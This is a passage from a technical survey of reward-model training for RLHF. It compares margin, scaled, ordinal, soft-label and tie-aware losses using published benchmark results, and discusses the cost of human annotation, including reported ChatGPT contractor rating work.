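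NVIDIA's data allow a direct comparison of the losses. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale, from response 1 being much better to response 2 being much better. They could not mark a tie, but they could mark a pair as having no valid response. Under the guidelines, "slightly better" was for minor differences or matters of taste, while "much better" covered cases in which one answer was correct and the other was not. Annotators who saw no other difference were supposed to prefer the shorter answer. Some "slightly better" labels may therefore reflect only a difference in length, yet the margin loss still gave them a margin of 1.

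The researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair and rounded the result. They dropped the 10 per cent of pairs on which even these three grades were far apart and the 22 per cent whose average rounded to zero, leaving 6,766 pairs for training. They then trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, some directly and some after first training it to predict the helpfulness ratings in the same dataset. The table gives overall RewardBench accuracy in per cent.

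| Loss | Trained directly | Starting from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin of 1, 2 or 3 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled by 1, 2 or 3 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

When training started from Llama, the margin did not change the average score, but it raised safety from 90.5 to 94.6 per cent and lowered reasoning from 97.9 to 94.8. In the second column, the helpfulness model scored 93.0 before any preference training. The margin loss did not improve on that score, and only the scaled loss did.

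The advantage of scaling is modest and may be partly due to chance. RewardBench has 2,985 test items, so each overall score has a standard error of roughly half a point, and the researchers also used RewardBench to choose which checkpoint of each model to report. When they removed 42 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, the best scaled model's score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. A difference of a few tenths of a point is therefore too small to show that one loss is better than another.

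The differences were smaller still when the researchers used the same three losses in DPO. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user questions with a GPT-4 model as judge, the standard, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with a margin of error of almost three points. On AlpacaEval, also judged by GPT-4, they scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. These differences are too small to justify choosing one loss over the others.

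### How much is "much better"?

The grades only rank preferences by strength, so they don't determine the size of the margin m. The Llama 2 accuracies suggest that equal steps are a poor choice. If accuracy roughly tracks the typical win rate at each grade, the implied reward gaps are 0.20, 0.45, 0.75 and 1.45, from the weakest grade to the strongest. The step from "better" to "significantly better" is more than twice as large as either of the others. The smaller Llama 2 margin schedule covers a range similar to that of these gaps, and the larger one covers more than twice the range of the gaps.

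The zero point of the scale also matters. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators find A slightly better than B, and 40 per cent find B much better than A.

| How the loss uses the grades | Number for "slightly better" | Number for "much better" | A's fitted reward minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | | | 0.41 |
| Margin | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Margin | 0 | 2 | −0.27 |
| Weight | 1 | 3 | −0.69 |

Subtracting 1 from both margins reverses the result and puts B first, although the grades and the gap between the margins are unchanged. Weighting the labels also puts B first, by a wider gap, because 40 per cent of labels with a weight of 3 outweigh 60 per cent with a weight of 1. The developer may want B to come first, since the standard fit ignores how much people care. But the choice of margin schedule then decides whether a minority with strong preferences prevails, and a benchmark score is a poor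 basis for that decision.

Annotators may also use the grades differently. Suppose half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and all care equally, but A's supporters say "slightly better" while B's say "much better". Margins of 1 and 3 would put B's reward ahead by exactly 1, and weights of 1 and 3 would put it ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1. A standard Bradley–Terry fit would correctly give both responses the same reward. Rescaling each annotator's grades by that person's average would help, but it requires a record of who gave each label.

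Detailed guidelines don't remove the problem. In the NVIDIA data, agreement on direction and strength together was 0.489 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping the three most similar grades and dropping the most disputed pairs raised it to 0.843. Much of that rise is automatic, since the researchers measured agreement on grades they had selected for similarity. The selection still seemed to help training. Keeping the disputed pairs lowered the best scaled model's RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7, and also using all the annotations lowered it to 92.3.

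Still, the test with held-out annotators in HelpSteer3 showed that the grades carry information. But *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* cautions that the test doesn't establish that the grades are equally spaced or correspond to particular probabilities.

### Offsets in DPO

When the responses already have scores, the developer can compute a margin from them. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, call their version ODPO. For a chosen response c and a rejected response j, it subtracts from DPO's reward gap an offset of

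α f(score(c) − score(j)),

where f is an increasing function and α sets the size of the offset. With α = 0, ODPO is ordinary DPO. The scores can come from people or from a program such as a sentiment classifier.

The simplest choice is to use the score difference as the offset. The loss then depends on the gap in (reward − score), so training fits the Bradley–Terry model to that quantity. The resulting reward is the ordinary Bradley–Terry reward plus the score. In DPO, this is the same as replacing the reference probability q(y|x) with one proportional to q(y|x) e^(score/β), the target policy of reinforcement learning with the score as the reward. If the labels reflect the same quality as the score, the method counts that quality twice.

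Amini and colleagues tried this version but used the logarithm of the reward difference in their main tests. The logarithm is negative when the difference is below 1, which lowers the gap required by the loss instead of raising it. In their sentiment test, two reviews on opposite sides of the classifier's dividing line differ in reward by between 1 and 2, so the offset lies between 0 and 0.69. Two reviews on the same side differ by less than 0.5, so the offset is below −0.69. If the reward difference is Δ and the model's own gap is still zero, a label's weight is Δ/(1 + Δ). This weight is 0.64 for a difference of 1.8 and 0.05 for a difference of 0.05, compared with 0.5 for both under DPO. The log offset thus mainly reduces the influence of close pairs.

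In the sentiment test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They varied the penalty β and identified the models with the best trade-offs between positive sentiment and distance from the starting model. ODPO produced all of these models with 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs and 66 per cent of them with 7,500. Models trained with the logarithm of the reward difference reached a reward of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4 from the starting model, while those trained with the raw difference reached it only at a divergence of about 1.

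In a second test, on making a 2.7-billion-parameter model less toxic, DPO had little effect with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while ODPO cut toxicity by almost half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO did nearly as well as ODPO. This fits Meta's experience that preference strength matters less as data grow. But in both tests, the classifier that supplied the offsets also labelled the pairs and scored the results. ODPO could use exact score differences that DPO did not receive, and human grades are much less precise than those scores.

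A third experiment used scores from human annotators, who had rated summaries of Reddit posts on a seven-point scale. The researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter model on pairs with different scores, and GPT-4 then compared the ODPO and DPO models' summaries of 100 posts. ODPO won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 per cent of the comparisons at five settings of sampling randomness. With 100 posts, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so only the 62 per cent is clearly above half. ODPO's average win rate against the human-written summaries was higher than DPO's at every setting, and significantly higher at two.

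SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, also subtracts a margin but uses the same one for every pair, whether the label reflects a decisive preference or a guess. Its reward is the response's average log-probability per token, with no reference model. SimPO is a useful baseline because a method that uses preference grades should at least do better than one that doesn't.

### Margins from the model's own judgement

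Most preference datasets have no grades. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, avoid the need for them by computing an "act-adaptive margin" from the reward model itself. Their reward model keeps the part of the language model that predicts text, and the margin is

M = text-prediction loss on the rejected response − text-prediction loss on the chosen response.

M is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The label gets more weight when M is positive, meaning the model assigns the chosen response a higher probability, and less when M is negative. A second loss term trains the model to keep predicting text well, so that its probabilities remain informative.

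The algebra for ODPO applies here too. M is a difference between two response scores, so the fitted reward is the ordinary Bradley–Terry reward plus the response's log-probability. The method therefore builds in the assumption that likelier text is better. The formula also sums the prediction loss over tokens, and longer responses usually have a larger total. Unless the implementation averages over tokens, M will favour short responses, possibly by enough to outweigh the label.

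Fang and colleagues developed the method for role-play, in which a chatbot imitates a character. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on fewer than 5,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of two qualities. They then measured how often the models agreed with human labels on 2,000 test pairs, half of them with characters absent from training. The table gives the average agreement in per cent.

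| Training method | Consistency with the character's background | Attractiveness of the character |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 56.5 | 55.1 |
| Adaptive margin only | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| Margin and text-prediction term | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Both, plus machine-selected extra data | 69.4 | 68.2 |

The paper's main reported gain of 13 percentage points includes the effect of the extra data. The margin alone adds 8.5 points on one quality and 6.4 on the other, far more than human grades added in the NVIDIA comparison. But the standard model was close to guessing on unfamiliar characters, scoring 50.8 and 52.0 per cent. The researchers trained for two passes over a small dataset, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that its Bradley–Terry models overfitted when trained for more than one. The margin may therefore have helped partly by limiting overfitting that a shorter run would have avoided.

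The gains were smaller on general tasks, for which the researchers trained on 80,000 Skywork pairs and also tested margins that GPT-4o assigned to each pair. On RewardBench, the standard loss scored 87.4 per cent, GPT-4o's margins 88.2 and the adaptive margin 90.5. Most of the adaptive margin's gain was in reasoning. On JudgeBench, a harder set of questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the three methods scored 66.8, 66.2 and 68.1 per cent respectively. The adaptive margin raised JudgeBench accuracy on code from 59.5 to 66.7 per cent but lowered it on mathematics from 85.7 to 75.0.

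A margin of this kind can also entrench the model's mistakes. When a pair's rewards are still equal, a correct label has a weight of 0.88 if the model's text probabilities agree with it (M = 2), but only 0.12 if they contradict it (M = −2). The model therefore learns least from the labels that could correct it. Giving contradicted labels less weight helps only when those labels are wrong. Fang and colleagues also used M to select the extra training data. With the larger of two starting datasets, accuracy rose for two rounds of selection and then fell back to its starting level. They suspect that the model had overfitted to noisy data.

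### Scaling the margin by uncertainty

The same margin may be reasonable for a clear question and excessive for a vague one, on which people's choices are noisier. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* keeps the human grades and adds a learned scale q for each prompt, limited to values between 0.5 and 2. It proposes two replacements for d − m:

d/q − τm and (d − τm)/q,

where m is 1, 2 or 3 and τ sets the overall size of the margins. With τ = 1 and m = 2, the first expression turns positive at a gap of 1 when q is 0.5 and at a gap of 4 when q is 2. The second always turns positive at a gap of 2, and a larger q only makes the loss less sensitive around that point.

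To estimate q, the researchers split the prompts into five groups and trained five preliminary models, each on four of the groups. They compared each model's reward gaps on the remaining group with the human margins, and trained a small network to predict q from features of the prompt. Prompts whose gaps are smaller than the margins tend to get a larger q, so their labels count for less in the final training. The gap may be too small because the prompt is ambiguous or because the preliminary model was wrong, and the researchers say their method can't distinguish the two.

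The paper proves that the scale for a single prompt can be recovered only if the margins can't be written as differences between response scores. This is also the condition under which the reward doesn't simply absorb an offset. A prompt with only one comparison never meets it. Even with exact knowledge of the model's comparison scores, only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in the HelpSteer3 training data did. For the other prompts, recovering the scale depends on the network generalising from one prompt to another.

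The researchers trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3. They then used a Skywork reward model to compare the models' answers with those of a DPO model on 800 prompts. The best version used the second expression and divided each response's log-probability ratio by its length. The table gives percentage win rates against DPO, with ties counted as half a win.

| Method | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
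|---|---|---|
| DPO with fixed margins for each grade | 50.6 | 54.8 |
| ODPO | 51.4 | 52.8 |
| SimPO | 51.2 | 58.9 |
| Learned scale, first expression | 56.9 | 53.3 |
| Learned scale, second expression | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| Learned scale, second expression, adjusted for length | 61.5 | 65.3 |

Fixed margins did not detectably improve on DPO for the smaller model and improved on it only slightly for the larger one. The best method's lead is well outside the sampling error for the prompts. It also led on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 compared the larger models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-adjusted method won 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 16.4 per cent for DPO and 15.3 per cent for SimPO. But each figure comes from a single training run, the researchers did not fully retune the competing methods, and their own method took more computation to train because it needed five preliminary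 models.

How much the strength grades contributed is also unclear. When the researchers fixed q at 1 but kept the grades and the length adjustment, the larger model's win rate on the 800 prompts fell from 65.3 to 56.6 per cent, slightly below that of SimPO, which ignores the grades. On a smaller test with HelpSteer2, the full method won 64.7 per cent of comparisons against DPO, and SimPO won 63.0 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error for 224 prompts. A version with the learned scale and one constant margin would isolate the effect of the grades, but the main comparisons don't include one.

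## What do labels finer than a binary choice add?

Developers can convert a grade such as "much better" into a margin, whose size they choose. They can also use the grade as a target probability, or learn from the data where one grade ends and the next begins. Other sources of detail are several people's votes on a pair, ratings of single responses, separate judgements of accuracy and style, and written reasons. Most of these help somewhat, but they add least on close pairs, where binary labels are least reliable.

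### Several votes on one pair

Suppose seven of ten annotators choose A over B. If the developer records only the majority's choice, the loss is the usual −log σ(d), which keeps falling as A's lead d grows. A soft label keeps the 7-to-3 split by using 0.7 as the target:

−0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d).

This loss is lowest at d = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

Ten separate labels on the pair would give the same loss multiplied by ten, so a soft label adds nothing to a dataset that already keeps every vote. It helps when the three dissenting votes would otherwise be discarded.

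Small panels give limited protection against reward gaps that grow without bound. If 70 per cent of people prefer A, three annotators will be unanimous 37 per cent of the time, and their soft label is then the same as an ordinary win. Ten annotators would be unanimous only 3 per cent of the time, but the developer could have collected those ten votes on ten different pairs. If the pairs are similar and the network pools them, ten single votes give as much information about their common reward gap and cover more kinds of text. Repeated votes are more useful when the network is likely to memorise pairs, or when the developer wants to know which pairs people disagree about.

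### Grades as probabilities

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) get a soft label from a single annotator. They give each grade a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "the same", and use that number as the target in the loss above. They contrast this with Llama 3, whose developers collected four grades, treated the top two as equivalent and discarded the rest.

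The method assumes that the average label annotators give a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A. Binary labels from randomly chosen annotators satisfy this automatically, but graded labels may not. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer A, 30 per cent prefer B, and everyone calls their preferred response "slightly better", which is scored 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The average is then 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6, and the fitted gap is 0.41 instead of 0.85.

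Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of the population would prefer that response. Annotators would then be predicting other people's preferences instead of stating their own. Liu and colleagues cite Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The average of guesses about public taste may be less accurate, for instance if most annotators come from one group and assume everyone shares its tastes.

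When the assumption holds, finer labels are less noisy. With a true share of 0.7, a binary label has a variance of 0.21. An ideal three-level label is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, which keeps the mean at 0.7 and lowers the variance to 0.06. An ideal five-level label is 0.75 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2, which has the same mean and a variance of 0.01.

The general proof by Liu and colleagues relies on random rounding, which can turn a fine label into a coarse one with the same average. For example, 0.75 can become 1 three times out of four and 0 otherwise. Because this rounding only adds noise, they conclude that finer labels never raise the Rademacher complexity above its value for binary labels. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, and it appears in upper bounds on the error on new data.

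The theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement, though. If 70 per cent of people firmly prefer A, 30 per cent firmly prefer B, and all of them use the top grade, a five-level label gives no more information than a binary one. To reach a variance of 0.01, each annotator would need to know the population's split almost exactly.

### Tests with a simulated annotator

The annotator in the paper's experiments was a Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters. It supplied a preference probability for each pair, so the split was known. The researchers drew labels of different fineness from these probabilities and used them to train reward models from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, five times for each kind of label. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

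| Labels | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

The differences on held-out pairs are no larger than the usual variation between runs. On RewardBench, a third level added about 3.5 points, while two more levels added less than one. Part of this gain probably comes from copying a stronger model. The simulated annotator topped the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, and finer labels conveyed its scores more precisely, which can't happen with human annotators who have no such scores in mind.

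In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share that were ties. Each tie had a target of 0.5. The last two columns give the cross-entropy between the reward model's predictions and the simulated annotator's probabilities, where lower is better. A model that gave every response the same reward would score 0.69.

| Share of ties | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench | Llama, cross-entropy | Gemma, cross-entropy |
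|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6 | 83.2 | 1.04 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7 | 84.9 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5 | 82.8 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5 | 82.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2 | 49.3 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The paper concludes that including a certain proportion of ties improves learning. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose by up to 1.7 points, but RewardBench accuracy showed no consistent gain. Ties had a much clearer effect on the size of the rewards. When trained without ties, both models ranked more than 90 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, but their predicted probabilities scored worse than always predicting 50 per cent, so many of their reward gaps must have been far too wide. Making a quarter of the training pairs ties corrected most of this excess, which matters for policy training even if the ranking stays the same.

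### Learning where the grades begin

*Beyond Binary Preferences* models the annotator differently and tests the model on human grades. The annotator perceives the reward gap plus logistic noise and reports a grade according to where the total falls on a line divided by thresholds. If grade k begins at the threshold t(k), then

Pr(grade k or higher) = σ(d − t(k)),

and the probability of a particular grade is the difference between two such terms. Training fits the thresholds along with the rewards, so the developer doesn't have to decide how many points "much better" is worth. A "slightly better" label also limits the gap from above as well as below, unlike a margin. The top grade has no upper limit, and the paper adds a penalty on large thresholds because a model that fits every grade could otherwise keep lowering its loss by stretching all rewards and thresholds together.

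The threshold account conflicts with the averaging assumption. Suppose the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and A's true lead is 1. Then 73 per cent of annotators would pick A in a forced choice. Their grades, scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, average 0.69, and training on them as soft labels gives a gap of 0.78 instead of 1. If annotators work with thresholds, soft labels preserve the order of the responses but shrink the gaps between them.

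The researchers compared learned thresholds against a margin, the scaled loss from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and soft labels whose probabilities the developer sets. The table gives average RewardBench scores in per cent.

| Training data and language model | Margin | Scaled loss | Soft labels | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
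| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

Learned thresholds have the highest average over the six rows, 78.5 per cent, but they come first in only three. The scaled loss averages 76.8, the margin 75.4 and soft labels 73.8. The ranking of the methods varies so much between language models that a lead of under two points is weak evidence that one method is better. The researchers also trained for eight passes over the data instead of the usual one, which may have hurt the losses that put no upper limit on the gap.

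A reward model trained together with its thresholds predicted a pair's grade to within one step on the seven-step scale for about 85 per cent of validation pairs, but only 72.5 per cent of the 448 test pairs. A margin-trained reward model with thresholds added afterwards did so for 48.7 per cent of the test pairs. Training the model and thresholds together therefore does help the model learn strength of preference, though less than the validation figure suggests.

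The threshold model also makes it possible to work out how much a grade is worth. Fisher information measures how precisely a large number of labels can determine the reward gap. With the four thresholds above, and assuming that they are known, one five-level grade carries as much information as this many binary labels:

| True reward gap | Five levels | Infinitely many levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
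| 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 7.4 |

Grades therefore add most on clear pairs. On close pairs, a graded label carries at most about a third more information than a binary one, however fine the scale. Detecting a 55 per cent preference takes about 780 binary judgements and would take about 610 graded ones. The gain would be smaller if annotators placed the thresholds between grades differently from one another.

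### A distribution over scores

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) moves the levels from the label to the reward. Its reward model reads one response and gives a probability to each score from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that the language model assigns to the nine digits as its next token. The chance that A beats B is then the chance that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

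Pr(A beats B) = Σ Pr(A scores s) × Pr(B scores less than s),

where the sum runs over the nine scores. Training maximises this probability for the recorded winner. The average score serves as the reward, so no gap can exceed 8, even if the network memorises a guess.

The paper treats a wide distribution as a sign of uncertainty and says that one with several peaks can capture disagreement between annotators. But binary labels don't determine the distribution's shape, just as they don't for the reward distributions of Siththaranjan and colleagues. The formula counts equal scores as a win for neither response, so when labels on a pair split evenly, the loss is lowest if the two scores never coincide. A model can achieve this by always giving response B a 5 and giving response A either a 1 or a 9 with equal probability. A's distribution then suggests strong disagreement, even if the annotators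 saw no difference between the responses and guessed.

Labels on single responses provide some of the missing information. The paper's second method, region flooding tuning, uses labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" to shift probability towards scores of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. A simple version counts only scores inside the labelled ranges, so scoring a good response 9 instead of 7 has no benefit when its rival is bad. The final version also counts some neighbouring combinations of scores, so that the higher score is rewarded.

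The controlled gains are small. When the researchers replaced the new loss with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Adding the quality labels changed the average over three general benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points. The researchers blame the uneven results on label noise, since an AI wrote the general-purpose labels and people made only simple corrections. They used more careful manual labels for role-play, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of role-play and general data:

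| Method | Pairs ranked correctly | Top-scored response is good |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73.8% | 51.2% |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 75.3% | 53.4% |
| Distribution over scores | 74.4% | 54.1% |
| Distribution with quality labels | 75.8% | 55.8% |

Quality labels ranked pairs only half a point better than the margin did. Their main benefit is a meaningful scale. On 100 good and 100 bad answers selected by experts, the model with quality labels tended to score the good ones between 7 and 9 and the bad ones between 1 and 3. A developer can use such scores to reject every answer below some standard. Bradley–Terry rewards can't be used this way, because comparisons within a prompt leave each prompt's zero point undetermined.

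### Ratings and comparisons

However, people agree less when they rate single items than when they compare them. In Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings, the 15 experts also rated every painting in their speciality from 1 to 5. Five experts covered each of three categories of 50 paintings, and they judged brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality separately. The same experts therefore provided 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons of the same works.

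The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and attribute, and the gap tended to be larger for subjective attributes such as artistic conception. One likely reason is that experts use the rating scale differently. A strict expert's 3 may mean the same as a generous expert's 4, but this difference disappears when each says which of two paintings is better.

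For each attribute, an expert gave 50 ratings but made 612 comparisons, about twelve times as many. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. But each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per expert, enough to place it in a ranking. A response in an RLHF dataset usually appears in only one comparison, so the advantage there could be smaller.

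Ratings were still useful for fixing the scale. The researchers used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as anchors, while the comparisons determined the order of the rest. They calculated scores with two methods, one based on Elo and one on a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by 0.28 points on average without anchors and by 0.16 with them. A developer could likewise combine many comparisons with a few ratings that several people have confirmed.

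### Attributes, spans and written reasons

Labelling each attribute separately also shows in what respects each response is better. Suppose A is more accurate, B is better organised, and the annotator prefers A. The Bradley–Terry loss then raises the reward of everything that distinguishes A, including its worse organisation, and only other pairs can correct this. Separate labels for accuracy and organisation credit each response for the right attribute without needing other pairs. People also find it easier to agree on such questions, as Safe RLHF found for helpfulness and safety. But separate labels don't show how much accuracy people would give up for better organisation, which overall preferences reflect implicitly. Developers have to choose those weights themselves or collect overall preferences too.

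In 2023, Wu, Hu and colleagues applied the same idea to parts of a response. Annotators marked spans of text that contained different kinds of error, such as irrelevant or false statements, and separate reward models learned to detect each kind. A false sentence in a long answer then lowers the reward for that sentence rather than for the text around it as well.

A written critique can identify both the attribute and the passage at fault. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques to train generative reward models, which write an assessment before naming a winner. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that match the human label. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model that reasons badly will still be right half the time. This kind of reward works better for mathematics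 problems, where a wrong derivation seldom leads to the right answer.

The researchers used a language model to compare models' critiques with those that people had written for HelpSteer3. It extracted the main points of each critique and measured their overlap. They estimated the rate of correct verdicts with flawed critiques at 26 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked, the best version of this method was right 92 per cent of the time when it used only the main points, while the same language model was right 73 per cent of the time without the human critique. The measure may sometimes be too strict, because a model can give a sound reason that the annotator didn't mention.

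In training, a correct verdict earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the critique overlapped sufficiently with the human one, while a wrong verdict earned nothing regardless of the critique. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, became more accurate on HelpSteer3's validation pairs than the same models trained on verdicts alone, and kept a steady lead after about 70 training steps. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers trained a separate model to predict this reward for pairs without a human critique. They updated it as the reward model's writing changed, and reported results comparable to those with human critiques on every pair.

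### The cost of detail

OpenAI is paying for several of these kinds of detail at once. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation based on leaked documents, reports that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. A summary of the investigation by the French technology site Clubic adds that contractors see four responses, note at least three points on which they do or don't match the intended behaviour, and rate each from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* gives the same scale. Clubic and IBTimes both rely on 404 Media's reporting, so they don't confirm it independently.

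One contractor reported earning more than $50 an hour. At $50 an hour, a binary judgement costs about $4.20 if reading the prompt and two responses takes five minutes. A grade that takes ten more seconds adds 14 cents, or about 3 per cent. Under the threshold model, it gives roughly 30 per cent more information than a binary label on a close pair, and a larger gain on a clear one. A second annotator doubles both the cost and the number of votes. Grades are therefore worth collecting, even though they solve few of the problems with close pairs.

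Critiques are harder to justify on cost alone. A critique that takes five minutes to write doubles the price of the pair. Wang and colleagues compared training with and without critiques on the same pairs, so their results don't show whether spending the money on extra pairs would have helped more. Their method of predicting the critique reward strengthens the case for critiques, since it needs human critiques for only part of the data.

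A contractor who rates four responses to a prompt reads the prompt once for six possible comparisons. However, the ratings can shift when the standard changes. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, one reviewer said that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. If a new guideline makes a contractor one point stricter with every response, the ratings are no longer comparable with last month's, but the differences between the four responses to a prompt stay the same. A developer who uses only those differences avoids the effect of such shifts but loses the absolute scale.

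Many of the rating differences will be zero. Even if contractors used all seven ratings equally often and independently, at least two of the four responses would tie 65 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry dataset that records only wins and losses can't include those tied pairs.

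## How can ties be modelled, and does training on them help?

In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed a model that gives ties their own probability, and Roger Davidson proposed a different one in 1970. Researchers have recently used both to train language models on tied pairs, which keeps reward gaps small when two responses are about equally good. The gains in response quality are smaller and less certain, and few of the experiments used ties that people had declared.

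### A threshold for noticing a difference

A Bradley–Terry annotator perceives the reward gap plus some noise, and picks A whenever the total is above zero, however slightly. Rao and Kupper argued that people can't always perceive such small differences. In their model, the annotator picks A only if the perceived gap is above a threshold α, picks B only if it is below −α, and otherwise declares a tie:

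Pr(A wins) = σ(d − α)

Pr(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

Pr(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α).

This is the threshold model of ordinal labels with three grades. Two equally good responses tie with probability (e^α − 1)/(e^α + 1), which is one half when α = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. At α = 0 there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The threshold also changes the odds between A and B. At a reward gap of 2, the Bradley–Terry odds in favour of A are 7.4 to 1. A threshold of 1.10 raises them to 16.5 to 1 among annotators who name a winner. The odds rise because most impressions in favour of B, the weaker response, are slight, so the threshold turns a larger share of them into ties than it does of impressions in favour of A.

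### A tie as a third option

Davidson wanted the odds between A and B to stay at e^d whether or not annotators can declare a tie, as Luce's choice axiom requires. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

Pr(tie) = 2ν √(Pr(A wins) × Pr(B wins)),

where ν sets how common ties are. Since the three probabilities add up to one, these two conditions give

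Pr(A wins) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

Pr(tie) = 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν).

A multinomial logit can model a tie as a third option whose reward is the average of the two responses' rewards plus ln(2ν), where the parameter ν controls how often ties occur. Two responses with equal rewards tie with probability ν/(1 + ν).

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set e^α = 3 and ν = 1, so that equal responses tie half the time in both models. The models then predict these probabilities of a win for A, a tie and a win for B:

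| Reward gap | Rao–Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.11 | 0.39, 0.47, 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.71, 0.25, 0.04 | 0.53, 0.39, 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 | 0.67, 0.30, 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.14, 0.01 |

As the reward gap grows, ties disappear much faster in the Rao–Kupper model than in Davidson's. In principle, a developer could use this difference to find out which model describes the annotators better, but reward gaps aren't observed, and the models differ less when compared at the same ratio of wins. If A wins ten times as often as B, the Rao–Kupper model predicts 31 per cent ties and Davidson's predicts 37 per cent. A developer would need about 640 judgements of such pairs to distinguish these rates reliably. If A wins a hundred times as often, the predictions are 7 and 17 per cent,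 which are easier to tell apart.

### How ties change the loss

In the Rao–Kupper model, the loss for a recorded winner is −log σ(d − α), which is the margin loss with the same margin α for every pair. The margin loss leaves some probability unassigned, and the Rao–Kupper model assigns it to ties. The margin α is then the smallest difference that the annotator reports.

This interpretation depends on the tie labels. If a developer removes them but keeps the margin, training stretches the reward gaps, as it does with any constant margin. If they stay in, labels that name a winner still increase the gap, but each tie pulls it back towards zero. The next table gives the weight with which one label moves the gap, for e^α = 3 and ν = 1.

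| Gap in favour of the recorded winner | Bradley–Terry, win | Rao–Kupper, win | Rao–Kupper, tie | Davidson, win | Davidson, tie |
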